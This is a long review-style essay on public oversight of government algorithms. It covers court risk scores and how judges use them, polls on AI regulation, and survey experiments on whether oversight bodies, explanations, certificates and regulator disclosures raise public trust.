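The council can't overturn judgments, so checking tools is kept separate from hearing appeals. But the council also promotes technology in the courts and runs the platform they use to share it, so a damning audit could embarrass the council itself. The council has no authority over the Supreme Court.

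The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, only gives advice. Its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), a group of experts appointed by member governments, published an ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018 and now has an advisory board on the subject. CEPEJ can't inspect or stop a tool, but its advice reaches the people who write the rules, and Luxembourg's judicial authority cites the board when it calls for human control over AI in courts.

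### Commissions and councils in the United States

Risk scores are far more common in American courts. Eleven states use them statewide in pretrial decisions, as do roughly 180 to 230 counties in other states, depending on the count. The bodies that check them tend to have close ties to the courts.

In Virginia and Pennsylvania, sentencing commissions built risk tools for judges. The chief justice, the governor and the legislature each help choose the commissions' members. The commissions hold sentencing records, so they can test a tool's predictions against later convictions. Pennsylvania's commission worked on its tool for about a decade and abandoned earlier designs after heavy criticism at public hearings. In 2019 it adopted a modest version that identifies when judges should seek more information about a defendant. The commission could drop a bad design because it built the tool itself,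 but this also means it checks its own work when it validates the tool.

California separates the roles a little more. A 2019 law requires the local agencies that produce pretrial scores to have their tools validated at least every three years. The state's Judicial Council, whose members are mostly judges appointed by the chief justice, publishes data on outcomes and possible bias. The law relies mainly on publishing this information, rather than on ordering agencies to stop using a tool.

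### How judges use the scores

All these designs focus on the software, but its effect depends on how judges use it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings there. She also interviewed 46 lawyers and pretrial officers and watched 50 hours of hearings in one court. In these hearings, which often last about five minutes, a judge decides whether to release a defendant, set conditions such as bail, or keep the person in jail until trial.

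The judges used the scores selectively. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he looks for the reasons behind a high score. But he also said the number is most useful when he has run into court without reading the file, which is when he is least able to notice a mistake. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. The tool didn't count weapons, and in another case she detained a defendant who had a low score but whose gun had an extended magazine.

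Politics also affected how judges used risk scores. If a judge releases someone who then hurts a person, the story may be in the next day's newspaper, whereas hardly anybody hears about a harmless defendant who stays in jail. A score can protect a judge from blame, and Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cites one to justify setting bond for a defendant whom the victim wants locked up. When a score was inconvenient, judges said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief moral reason for ignoring it.

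Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that they use them punitively, since Judge Hall's example and Judge Garcia's crack case both favoured the defendant. The study also relies mainly on judges' own accounts and did not systematically measure who went to jail.

Judges in Virginia also used risk scores selectively. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges changed their sentencing after the state introduced the scores, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. For example, they were more lenient with young defendants, whom the tool tends to rate as risky. Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in imprisonment or reoffending. Leniency toward the young may be good sentencing, since many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy.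 But because judges departed from the recommendations, nobody could have predicted the tool's effect by testing only its accuracy.

### Auditing decisions as well as software

Suppose a tool gives a low score to 1,000 defendants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, and is equally accurate for both groups. Judges cite the score and release 900 of the defendants from the north, but they set it aside for 300 of those from the south and release only 700. An auditor who tested only the software would find nothing wrong, but comparing scores with decisions would show that defendants from the south were three times as likely to stay in jail.

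That gap wouldn't prove bias, because more of the southern cases might involve guns, which the tool ignores. The auditor would need to know the charges and the judges' reasons, so a useful mandate would require courts to record the score, the decision and a reason for any departure. Judges may give formulaic reasons, as Esthappan's observations suggest. Busy judges might also start following the scores to avoid the paperwork, in which case the audit would reduce their independence.

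An overseer could publish these figures for a whole court without criticising any single judgment. Figures for each judge would reveal more but be riskier to publish. Before an election, an opponent could attack a judge for every released defendant who committed a crime, while no figures could show how many of the detained would have committed none if released. France has gone further than most countries to prevent such comparisons, making it a crime in 2019 to use judges' names from published rulings to analyse or predict how they decide. A reasonable compromise might be to publish totals for each court and show judges their own figures in private, though the public would then have to trust the court to deal with judges whose figures are unusual.

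### What legal professionals think

People who work in the justice system are wary of algorithms but use them anyway. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 1,019 people who had experience in policing or law. Participants made a judgment about an invented case and received advice from an algorithm or a person. When they forecast reoffending, they gave more weight to an algorithm than to their peers or an experienced judge. When they decided on warrants, they relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In sentencing, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's.

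Yet the participants expressed misgivings about AI when Kennedy and colleagues asked for their views. The sample included police officers, paralegals and law students as well as judges, and following advice in a survey has no real consequences. Even so, an overseer shouldn't take judges' scepticism as evidence that they will resist a bad score. A national survey that Esthappan cites is another reason for caution. In it, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, but 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations.

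There is less evidence about the people who appear in court. In *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, Flórez Rojas (2025) argues from legal analysis and cases in five countries that confidence in courts erodes when their tools are opaque, reproduce bias or take over decisions without control. She proposes five principles, including timely oversight. Her argument is plausible, but she did not measure trust.

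No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust a court more when an independent body checks its software. The effect could be different for courts than for welfare agencies. Some people might be reassured that outsiders had examined a bail score, while others might suspect the government of interfering with judges, especially if a minister had appointed the outsiders.

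## Whether people trust government algorithms more when a body oversees them

In surveys, large majorities in Britain and the United States say they want somebody to oversee AI, but far fewer studies have tested whether people trust a government algorithm more once somebody does. The two experiments closest to that question found small effects or none.

### What people tell pollsters

In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI in Britain, polled 1,928 UK adults about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), by an associate director at the institute, reports that 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, while 1% said it was not at all important. It also reports that 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

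CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* described a survey result as 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. That seems to merge two questions, one about whether independence matters and one about powers. People also readily call something important when nobody mentions a price or an alternative. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a survey from a year earlier in which 58% favoured an independent regulator. Opinion may have moved in a year, but probably not by 31 points, so most of the gap likely comes from the wording.

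The earlier survey also asked the British question closest to trust. Of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years before, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*. Respondents were predicting their reaction to rules that didn't exist yet, which people are not especially good at. Over the same period, the share worried about the use of AI to decide who gets welfare rose from 44% to 59%, so demand for rules may have grown because people had become more afraid.

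American opinion looks similar, although the main survey is about advanced AI, not benefit scores or bail. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 US adults how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or more and 48% answered ten.

People were much less sure who should provide oversight. Respondents were asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them" and could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who picked a substantive option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

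Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion, but someone who distrusts every institution on the list would choose the same answer, and the survey can't distinguish the two. The question was also about who should run powerful AI, which is a different job from overseeing whoever runs it. A respondent who wanted companies to run the systems and a government inspector to monitor them could not have said so.

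The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the survey closest to government tools. People in OECD member countries said how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, such as lower costs, fair treatment and protection of personal data. The largest group, 35%, was confident in none of the six. More people were confident about better-tailored services (43%) than about transparency (34%) or fairness (35%). People were split on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37% confident and 36% not.

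The OECD also found that, of the attitudes it examined, confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately had by far the strongest link to optimism about government AI. This is the best polling evidence for the idea that oversight raises trust. The analysis took account of people's trust in the national government and the civil service, so general trust in government can't fully explain the link.

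Still, people may expect both good regulation and good government AI because they feel hopeful about technology. The causation could also run the other way, if someone who has had good experiences with an automated tax return concludes that the rules are working. The question was also about regulation meant to help businesses and citizens use technology responsibly, not about a body that inspects the government's own software.

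### Why wanting an overseer is different from trusting what it oversees

People may want an oversight body because they distrust an agency, and they may still distrust the agency once the body exists. In the British poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI. Many of the people who want a regulator therefore distrust the government that would have to create it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found general support for regulating AI but often only low to middling trust in governments or companies to do it well.

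Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide more direct evidence that demand for regulation and trust in government are separate. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries. It was higher among people who saw AI as risky, but it had no significant relationship with trust in government. Strong support for regulation is therefore probably a poor indicator of trust.

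The same survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random so that researchers could measure each feature's effect. The features were whether the rules put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Putting governments in charge instead of firms raised it by about a quarter as much.

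People chose a proposal with governments in charge roughly 51 or 52 times in 100. The preference for government was clearer for policing than for the workplace. People in Britain, the United States, Germany and China preferred government, while Brazilians slightly preferred that firms regulate themselves. The experiment did not include an independent body as an option, so its results can't be compared directly with the 89%. It suggests that people care more about what the rules are for than about who enforces them.

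Even when most people want an oversight body, creating one may raise trust only modestly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 89 of 100 residents want an independent body to check their benefits agency's software. Thirty of the 89 already trust the agency and want the body as a precaution. Another 40 are so suspicious of the government that they would distrust any body it appoints. Winning over the remaining 19 would be a very good result, but it would raise the number who trust the agency only from 30 to 49, still far below 89. Other splits are just as consistent with the poll, including one in which nobody changes their mind.

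### Few people have heard of the tools

Even those 19 would have to know that the body exists. In 2021, *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) asked residents of the county around Pittsburgh whether they knew of any algorithms that the city or county used to help make public decisions. Only 8% said yes and 25% were unsure, although the county was already well known to researchers for its child-welfare tool.

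The figure depends partly on the word "algorithm". When the survey listed specific tools, 52% recognised smart traffic lights and 29% recognised a predictive policing tool, while 34% recognised nothing on the list. Awareness of the other tools, most used for high-stakes decisions, was much lower. The 1,566 respondents were volunteers from a university's research registry, and only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey. Lin and colleagues adjusted the results for age, education and other characteristics, but people who sign up for research are probably better informed than most people, so true awareness may have been lower.

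Only 8% of respondents said they knew of one of the tools, but more than 40% said there was not enough oversight of them. At least three in ten were therefore judging the oversight of tools they didn't know of. Their answer may be sensible as a general view about government and computers, but they can't have been judging how the child-welfare tool in particular is overseen, and their answer might not change if that oversight improved.

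If the overseer were as little known as the algorithms, only one or two of the 19 persuadable residents would have heard of it. Trust would then rise from 30 to 31 or 32, a change too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

However, people who had dealt with a local government service were 2.8 times as likely to know of an algorithm as people who hadn't, and non-white respondents were nearly twice as likely as white ones. Those groups had more reason to care, so an overseer might affect the trust of benefit claimants and defendants without changing national polls. People who knew of the tools had most often heard about them in the news, which tends to cover software when it fails. Many people would presumably learn about an oversight body at about the same time as its findings.

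### Two experiments with an overseer in the story

An experiment can get around the problem of awareness by telling people about the overseer. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, reports a survey experiment in Belgium that did this. Every participant read about three federal AI projects, one that recognised potholes, one that predicted which tax returns were fraudulent, and one that tracked crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts were raising questions about privacy and that it wasn't always clear how such programs reach a decision.

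Some groups then read that the government had hired several independent data lawyers to supervise the projects and that a law would set out what agencies could use AI for. Others read further promises, for example that every decision would be fully explainable. A control group read none of this. The groups barely differed in their attitudes to the projects. In a second experiment, Kleizen and colleagues told some people that knowledgeable officials would review every result before a final decision, but this made little difference either. Information about fairness checks and data security may have helped slightly, but that result was not robust.

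This is the closest to a direct test of the central claim, because one group read about independent supervisors and another didn't. The paragraph about the supervisors also described the promised law, so a rise in trust could have come from either. But trust didn't change, so neither had much effect unless one raised trust and the other lowered it.

The lawyers were a weak version of an oversight body, though. The government had hired them, the text mentioned no powers for them, and they hadn't found anything, so a reader could reasonably have taken them for consultants. The experiment is good evidence that announcing supervision does little for trust, but much weaker evidence about a body that can open files, publish error rates and switch a tool off.

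People's existing beliefs predicted their answers far better than anything in the text did. Those worried about privacy were consistently less trusting. In the space for comments, one respondent recalled an agency withholding benefits because a computer had mixed up a date between the respondent and their mother. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports the same conclusion from the Belgian work, that prior trust in government and in AI matters more than information about ethics. The review also cites a 2024 survey in Portugal, in which people said transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust in government AI. Both findings can be true if people believe regulation would reassure them but aren't reassured by reading a paragraph about it.

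Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed people in government and in campaign groups. Officials tended to think they could earn trust one project at a time, through better technical and legal safeguards. Campaigners mostly judged new projects by their general picture of how governments use AI, which came largely from well-known failures. If the wider public does the same, an oversight body may build more trust by preventing scandals than by certifying individual tools. That effect would take years to appear, and a survey experiment could not detect it.

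The other close experiment, conducted in China, compared different kinds of supervisors. Participants imagined that they would soon receive a welfare payment, with the amount calculated by an AI system and confirmed by staff. A supervisory group oversaw the process, and the researchers randomly varied whether it consisted of political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens. They also varied whether the officials who operated the system, the company that developed it or the AI system itself had to answer to the group. Each person read three versions, and the analysis covered 978 people.

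Trust was highest when citizens were the supervisors and lowest when experts were, a gap of about 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.13 standard deviations. If one answer were picked at random from each group, the one about citizen supervisors would show more trust about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Whether officials or developers were held accountable made a somewhat bigger difference, about 0.3 points.

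The poor result for experts is a problem for the proposals by Purves and Davis and by Knowles and Richards, which rely on expert auditors. The researchers had expected experts to do better than citizens. They suspect that Chinese respondents see experts as close to the government, in which case the result might not hold in a country with more independent universities. The participants were also young, with an average age of about 30, and unusually trusting of both government and AI. People may prefer an overseer that would be worse at the job, since a panel of citizens could not have found the fault in the benefits agency's fraud score without someone to analyse the case files for them.

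Every version of the story included an oversight body, so the experiment can be used to compare how different bodies affect trust, but not to tell whether having one increases trust.

Participants were paid to read a short text about an overseer, and straight afterwards they had to say who was supervising and who had to answer to them. Of the 1,672 people who started, 578, just over a third, failed this check, and the researchers excluded them. Some were no doubt clicking through for the money. But people opening a letter from a benefits office have other things on their minds, and they may also fail to take in who oversees the algorithm.

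In a third experiment, *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026) start from the same idea as Knowles and Richards, that citizens can't judge AI themselves and must depend on intermediaries. Their conjoint experiment asks people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden to choose between regulatory arrangements that involve different stakeholders. The abstract they presented at a conference in April 2026 describes the design but gives no results. Respondents are asked which arrangement would regulate AI most effectively, so the experiment measures what they expect of regulators. Even a clear preference would not show how much the chosen regulator adds to trust in a benefits agency.

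### Seals, accuracy and explanations

Other experiments vary something an oversight body might provide, such as a certificate, a guarantee of competence, an appeal or an explanation. They suggest what a body would have to do to be noticed.

A certificate is the most obvious product of an audit. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that gives investment advice, finds mixed results in earlier work on labels. Security seals on shopping websites increased customers' trust, but a 2024 study of certification labels for AI found no effect. Another paper proposed a tipping point, where a label helps a product that seems rather untrustworthy but adds nothing to one that people already trust.

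If the tipping point is real, certificates would raise trust most in the tools that people doubt most, such as fraud scores and bail scores. That would be welcome if those tools were sound, and dangerous otherwise. The shopping result probably doesn't apply well to government. A customer looks for a seal because she is deciding whether to enter her card number and can go to another shop, while a claimant has no such choice.

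In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested whether an agency's competence to use its tool, which an overseer might certify, affects people's views of government AI. They gave 4,200 American adults short descriptions of AI in policing. The descriptions varied in whether the local sheriff or the FBI used the tool, whether it predicted crime or looked for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it properly.

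People clearly preferred the sheriff to the FBI, trusting local use more and being more willing to share data and pay taxes for it. Whether the agency was competent made no detectable difference. This null result is more informative than most because, with about 2,100 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. That is smaller than the gap between experts and citizens in the Chinese study.

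That is a reason to doubt that a clean audit would raise trust by showing that an agency is competent. People seem to have judged only by whom they trusted. They may have discounted the information because nobody independent vouched for it. If so, the same statement from an auditor might have worked, but Schiff and colleagues did not test this. Their result for the sheriff suggests that a local body might reassure people more than a national one with better statisticians, although people who like their local police force won't necessarily like a local inspector.

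British respondents paid more attention to performance. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment on systems that combine software and officials to process visas and parking permits. People found a system fairer and more acceptable when it was more accurate, cheaper and more transparent, and when applicants could appeal. They also preferred systems that didn't share data or involve a private company.

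More human involvement usually helped too, except when the parking officials had a lot of discretion. People then wanted less human input, perhaps because they didn't want permission to park to depend on an official's mood. Horvath and colleagues had also expected a strong human role to make up for a system's other defects, such as inaccuracy, but they found little evidence that it did. If people treat outside overseers the same way, an oversight body won't make a poor system acceptable to them.

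The descriptions in that experiment stated how accurate each system was. Outside an experiment, somebody has to measure accuracy, and the public has to believe the measurement. This need is probably the best argument the experiments offer for an oversight body. People may respond to the error rate and the right of appeal that the body secures, even if they feel nothing about the body itself.

Differences between the studies may explain why the American and British findings on performance look inconsistent. The American descriptions covered an agency's resources and expertise, from which readers had to infer how good its decisions would be, whereas the British experiment described accuracy directly. The British conjoint design also showed two systems side by side, which draws attention to their differences. The Americans saw only one description and, like real claimants, had nothing to compare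 it to.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people respond to hearing about a tool's dangers. Each of 1,198 British participants read about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described people doing the work, and others described AI doing it, with advantages such as greater efficiency. The rest described the same advantages but also warned either that the government would come to depend on the AI, that the AI's decisions would be hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

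Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, about a third of a standard deviation. Each warning lowered trust below the level for human officials, even though people still read about the benefits. The feeling of losing control changed more, rising on a seven-point scale from 4.14 for human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43 with a warning. About two-thirds or more of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

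An oversight body that does its job will publish this sort of warning, so the experiment supports the fear that oversight can lower trust, at least in the short run. But no version of the text offered a remedy, so the experiment doesn't show whether an overseer would also have a compensating effect. Telling people that a decision can't be challenged lowers trust. One extra version of the text, saying that an independent body will hear the challenge, would have shown how much of that trust, if any, an overseer can restore.

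Even the favourable description, which raised people's trust, lowered their sense of control by 0.36 points. An overseer might affect that sense of control more than trust, since its purpose is to let someone outside the agency say no. Researchers who measured only trust would miss this effect.

Wuttke and colleagues presumably measured a passing reaction more than a lasting change of mind, which is also a reason to treat all of these numbers cautiously. Participants rated how far they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests in general. They had formed that attitude over decades, yet it moved by half a point after one page about efficient software.

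Explanations have a better record of raising trust than most safeguards. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the first, with 717 people, any explanation of a recommendation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested another kind of explanation, which gave specific instructions. *Explaining why the computer says no* (2023) finds that explanations increase trust more than access to the algorithm does. Some of that trust extended to the official who made the decision, although the effects varied with the type of decision.

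These results are evidence against Knowles and Richards's conjecture that explaining a system to the public may reduce trust in it. They fit O'Neill's view that people need information they can use. They also suggest that an oversight body would increase trust more by making an agency explain its decisions than by having it publish its source code. But an explanation that persuades people to follow a recommendation only helps them if the recommendation is right. A persuasive explanation of a faulty fraud score could stop a wrongly accused family from appealing, so somebody would have to check the explanations too.

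### From a paragraph in a survey to a real institution

Participants in these experiments read about a hypothetical safeguard for about a minute and answer immediately. With real institutions, people remember what an ombudsman did last time, or they have never heard of him. Removing these differences lets the experiments isolate the safeguard's effect, but it also means the results may not carry over to real institutions.

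Some of the differences make experiments overstate the effect of an overseer. Everyone in the survey learns about the overseer. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, especially if they see several versions in a row. They also have nothing at stake, so it is easier for them to feel reassured. Other differences make experiments understate the effect. A one-paragraph description can't reproduce the effect of ten years of published audits, or of a neighbour getting her money back because the overseer stepped in. The real effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest.

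The Revenue NSW case shows how a real body can raise or lower trust. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) examines this Australian state agency, which collects unpaid fines and may take the money directly from a debtor's bank account. The agency automated these seizures, and the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% of the orders recovered money. The system did not consider whether a debtor was vulnerable, and complaints accumulated.

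The state's Ombudsman investigated and concluded that full automation was unlawful because the law required a person to exercise judgement. His criticism and the bad press left a general distrust of the agency's ability to handle technology. In 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning tool that identifies debtors who resemble people known to be vulnerable. The tool shields them from automatic seizure, and a caseworker contacts them to discuss alternatives to payment. The wider programme won a government award in 2019, and in 2021 the state government presented the tool as an example of trustworthy AI.

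A survey during the Ombudsman's inquiry might well have found that oversight was damaging trust, and one a few years later might have found the opposite. An experiment that measures attitudes only once could not have captured both. The case doesn't prove that oversight restored trust, because the award and the praise came from the same government that ran the tool. Smith and colleagues interviewed developers, managers, the minister, regulators and people who represent affected citizens, but did not survey debtors. They credit the tool's acceptance to six things the agency did, including being unusually honest and leaving decisions to people. The Ombudsman may have given the agency the reason to start doing them.

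### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how much people trust a government algorithm with no overseer and the same algorithm under an independent body with real powers and a record of findings. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could read about an invented benefits agency and its fraud score, with only the oversight differing between groups.

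| Group | What participants read about checks on the fraud score |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | The agency's own staff review the score every year |
| C | An outside body can inspect the score and stop its use, and has not reported yet |
| D | The same body has inspected the score and found no serious fault |
| E | The body found that the score wrongly flags temporary workers, and the agency repaired it |
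| F | The body found the same fault, and the agency has changed nothing |

Comparing A with C shows the effect of having an overseer, comparing B with C shows the effect of placing it outside the agency, and comparing C with D shows the effect of a clean report. Group E is the most relevant in practice because the best-known bodies are known for finding faults. If people in E trust the agency more than people in A do, a body can publish bad news and still leave trust higher than it would be with no overseer.

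Group F tests for the false reassurance that critics fear. Trust there ought to fall well below its level in D and E.

The researchers would have to plan for small effects. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the expected difference in standard deviations. An effect of 0.13, like the gap between citizens and experts in China, would require about 950 people per group, or 5,700 in all. That is more than in any of the single-country experiments described here, but far fewer than in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Researchers should also ask people in group A what checks they had assumed were in place. Many may already assume that somebody inspects government software, so being told that a body exists would not be new information to them.

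The researchers should keep people who fail the attention check in the main analysis and report results for the attentive ones separately. If they excluded those who fail, they would estimate an overseer's effect only on people who notice it, but a minister deciding whether to create one needs to know its effect on everyone.

Asking people about trust would not be enough because, as O'Neill argued, people's actions are better evidence when they have a choice. In an experiment, participants could do a short task for a bonus and choose whether an algorithm or a person marks it, after some of them learn that outside experts have tested the algorithm. The test would have to be real, because an experiment on trust shouldn't lie to people. If the participants who know about the test choose the algorithm more often, they are relying on the experts with their own money at stake. The subtitle of the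 robo-adviser paper raises the possibility that a check could decide how people invest without affecting the trust they report.

A benefits agency with a real overseer could test whether telling claimants about it affects their trust and behaviour. If the agency writes to 20,000 claimants every year, it could add two sentences to a random half of the letters, explaining what the overseer found and how to complain to it. Three months later, researchers could survey both groups, and the agency could count how many people in each had promptly reported a change of income or appealed against a decision. People may appeal because they expect a fair hearing, so more appeals would not necessarily mean less trust. The researchers would need to ask people why they appealed.

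## Evidence from regulators, election audits and police review boards

Financial regulators, school inspectors, election auditors and police complaints boards already do much of what an oversight body for algorithms would do. They check things that most people can't check and report what they find. Researchers have tested how the public reacts when some of these watchdogs punish somebody, disclose an error or admit their own failure. The experiments on government AI did not cover these situations. The gains in trust are mostly small, and they seem to come more from what people read about a watchdog's work than from knowing that it exists.

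These bodies are imperfect comparisons for algorithm oversight. Most regulators inspect private firms, whereas an algorithm oversight body would be one part of the state inspecting another, and people who distrust the government may distrust both. Party loyalty affects people's views of elections far more than their views of routine services such as parking permits. Police boards mostly judge what one officer did on one occasion, while a faulty fraud-scoring algorithm harms people across thousands of cases. Most people also never deal with a regulator directly, as van Erp notes in *Citizen perceptions of regulatory enforcement styles*, but benefit claimants often deal with their agency.

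### Trust in regulators and trust in what they regulate

An oversight body that finds fault with a benefits agency's fraud-scoring algorithm may gain public trust while the agency loses it, just as diners may trust a hygiene inspector more and restaurants less after the inspector closes a dirty kitchen. Defenders of oversight mainly hope to raise trust in the agency, so they need more than evidence that people trust a regulator.

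Regulators often publish information about the firms they supervise, partly to push those firms to improve, a practice researchers call targeted transparency. In *Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2024), Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Bouwman tested how it affects trust in the regulated sector, using a representative sample of 5,303 people in the Netherlands. They wrote 12 versions of these disclosures, covering consumer rights, safety in health care and safety at nuclear plants. The disclosures generally did not undermine trust and raised it a little, though the effect depended on the field and on how the regulator framed the information.

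This evidence fits the central claim more closely than most research on regulators, because it measures trust in the organisations being inspected. It also counts against the worry that inspection reports make people suspicious of whatever is inspected. But people already know that nuclear plants exist and expect someone to check them, which isn't true of fraud scores.

A regulator's powers may also affect trust. Maman, Feldman and Levi-Faur studied this in *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms*. An earlier version, *Varieties of Regulatory Regimes and their Effect on Public Trust*, describes two survey experiments in which 1,195 people considered an invented financial technology company under nine kinds of regulation. A later review reports that people were more trusting when they read that the regulator could enforce its rules than when the description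 omitted this. In the Belgian experiment on government AI, by contrast, the text gave the supervising lawyers no powers, and trust hardly changed.

*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, describes an experiment on trust in the regulators themselves. Each of the 1,546 Dutch participants read about one of three regulators, which oversee schools, health care and financial markets. A control group read only a general description of the regulator. The others also read that it had given an organisation that broke the rules a year to improve and then imposed a sanction. Some of these participants learned only of the decision, while others also read how the regulator had reached it, why, or both.

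Reading about the decisions raised trust in the education and health inspectorates. For the financial regulator, the AFM, the estimated effects were also positive but too small to distinguish from chance. The version that explained the reasons raised trust more than the others only for the education inspectorate. Overall, the differences between versions accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust.

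The result may be due as much to the punishment as to the openness. The control group never read that the regulator had caught anybody, and participants generally approved of the sanction more than of the second chance. The regulators also had a stake in the findings. They paid for the data collection, according to Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, and three of the six authors worked for them, although the paper reports the disappointing result for the AFM.

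Before the experiment, 63% of participants agreed that the AFM does its job well, but only 28% said they had a reasonably good idea of what it does. So at least a third trusted a watchdog whose work they didn't know much about. An algorithm oversight body could benefit from similar goodwill.

A larger experiment, *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2024), gives less reason for optimism. It surveyed 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway about regulators of food, finance and data protection. Telling people how a regulator had responded to a violation had no overall effect on their trust in it. But trust was 0.14 points higher on a seven-point scale when the regulator imposed a heavy fine instead of a warning, and 0.13 points higher when it read the rules strictly instead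 of flexibly. Each difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

One story resembles a failure of government software. Hackers steal patients' health records from a hospital's insecure web server, and the data protection regulator steps in. In this story, the fine added only 0.07 points. News of the regulator's action raised trust in the regulator in Israel but lowered it in Norway, where trust in regulators was among the highest of the six countries. Norwegians may have assumed that hospitals already kept records safe, in which case they would have learned from the story mainly that the regulator had missed a problem.

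### When the watchdog has failed

An oversight body will eventually approve a faulty tool and have to decide whether to disclose the mistake. The AFM was in a similar position in June 2016, when it was about to announce an error in its own supervision. Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018), in *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, knew the date in advance and surveyed 819 members of the AFM's consumer panel five days before the announcement. Two days after it, 564 of them answered a second survey. In that survey, one group read the AFM's press release, which apologised and described planned improvements. Three other groups each read a news article about the error, and a control group read nothing.

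| What people read | Change in perceived competence, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.22 |
| The AFM's press release | −0.26 |
| *Het Financieele Dagblad* | −0.52 |
| *De Telegraaf* | −0.48 |
| The website Nu.nl | −0.50 |

The press release did no detectable harm compared with reading nothing, but the articles roughly doubled the fall. None of the texts significantly lowered people's belief that the AFM was honest or acted in the public's interest. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that the AFM may have protected itself by breaking the news first, a tactic crisis communication specialists call "stealing thunder".

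The experiment can't show that the tactic worked. Confidence in the AFM's competence fell even in the control group, where 60 of the 113 people had already seen the news elsewhere, so the announcement probably reduced trust in the AFM somewhat. To learn whether candour limited the damage, researchers would need a group that heard about the error from journalists while the AFM stayed quiet. The panel was also unusual in that four in five members were men, the average age was 61, and about half invested in the stock market. One of the three authors worked for the AFM.

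In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) gave 1,568 Danes news stories in which a regulator had failed, for example by being too lax with a hospital whose patient data leaked. Depending on the version, the regulator then stayed silent, made an excuse, justified what it had done, apologised or promised action. A control version did not mention any request for comment.

When the regulator had been too lax, a justification or a promise of action often worked better than silence. Both worked in the finance story, but only the promise clearly helped in the data protection story, and only the justification in the food safety story. Regulators that accepted responsibility did no better than those that only admitted there was a problem. When the financial regulator was accused of being too strict, nothing it said made any difference.

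Candour seems to limit the loss of trust somewhat, provided it comes with a reason or a remedy, but trust still ended up a little below the middle of the scale. An oversight body that had missed a fault in a fraud score would probably do better to explain how it will test such scores in future than just to apologise. The success of justifications is less comforting, because a justification appeals to some shared value and readers of a short news story can't tell whether it is true. A regulator could recover trust this way without getting any better at its job.

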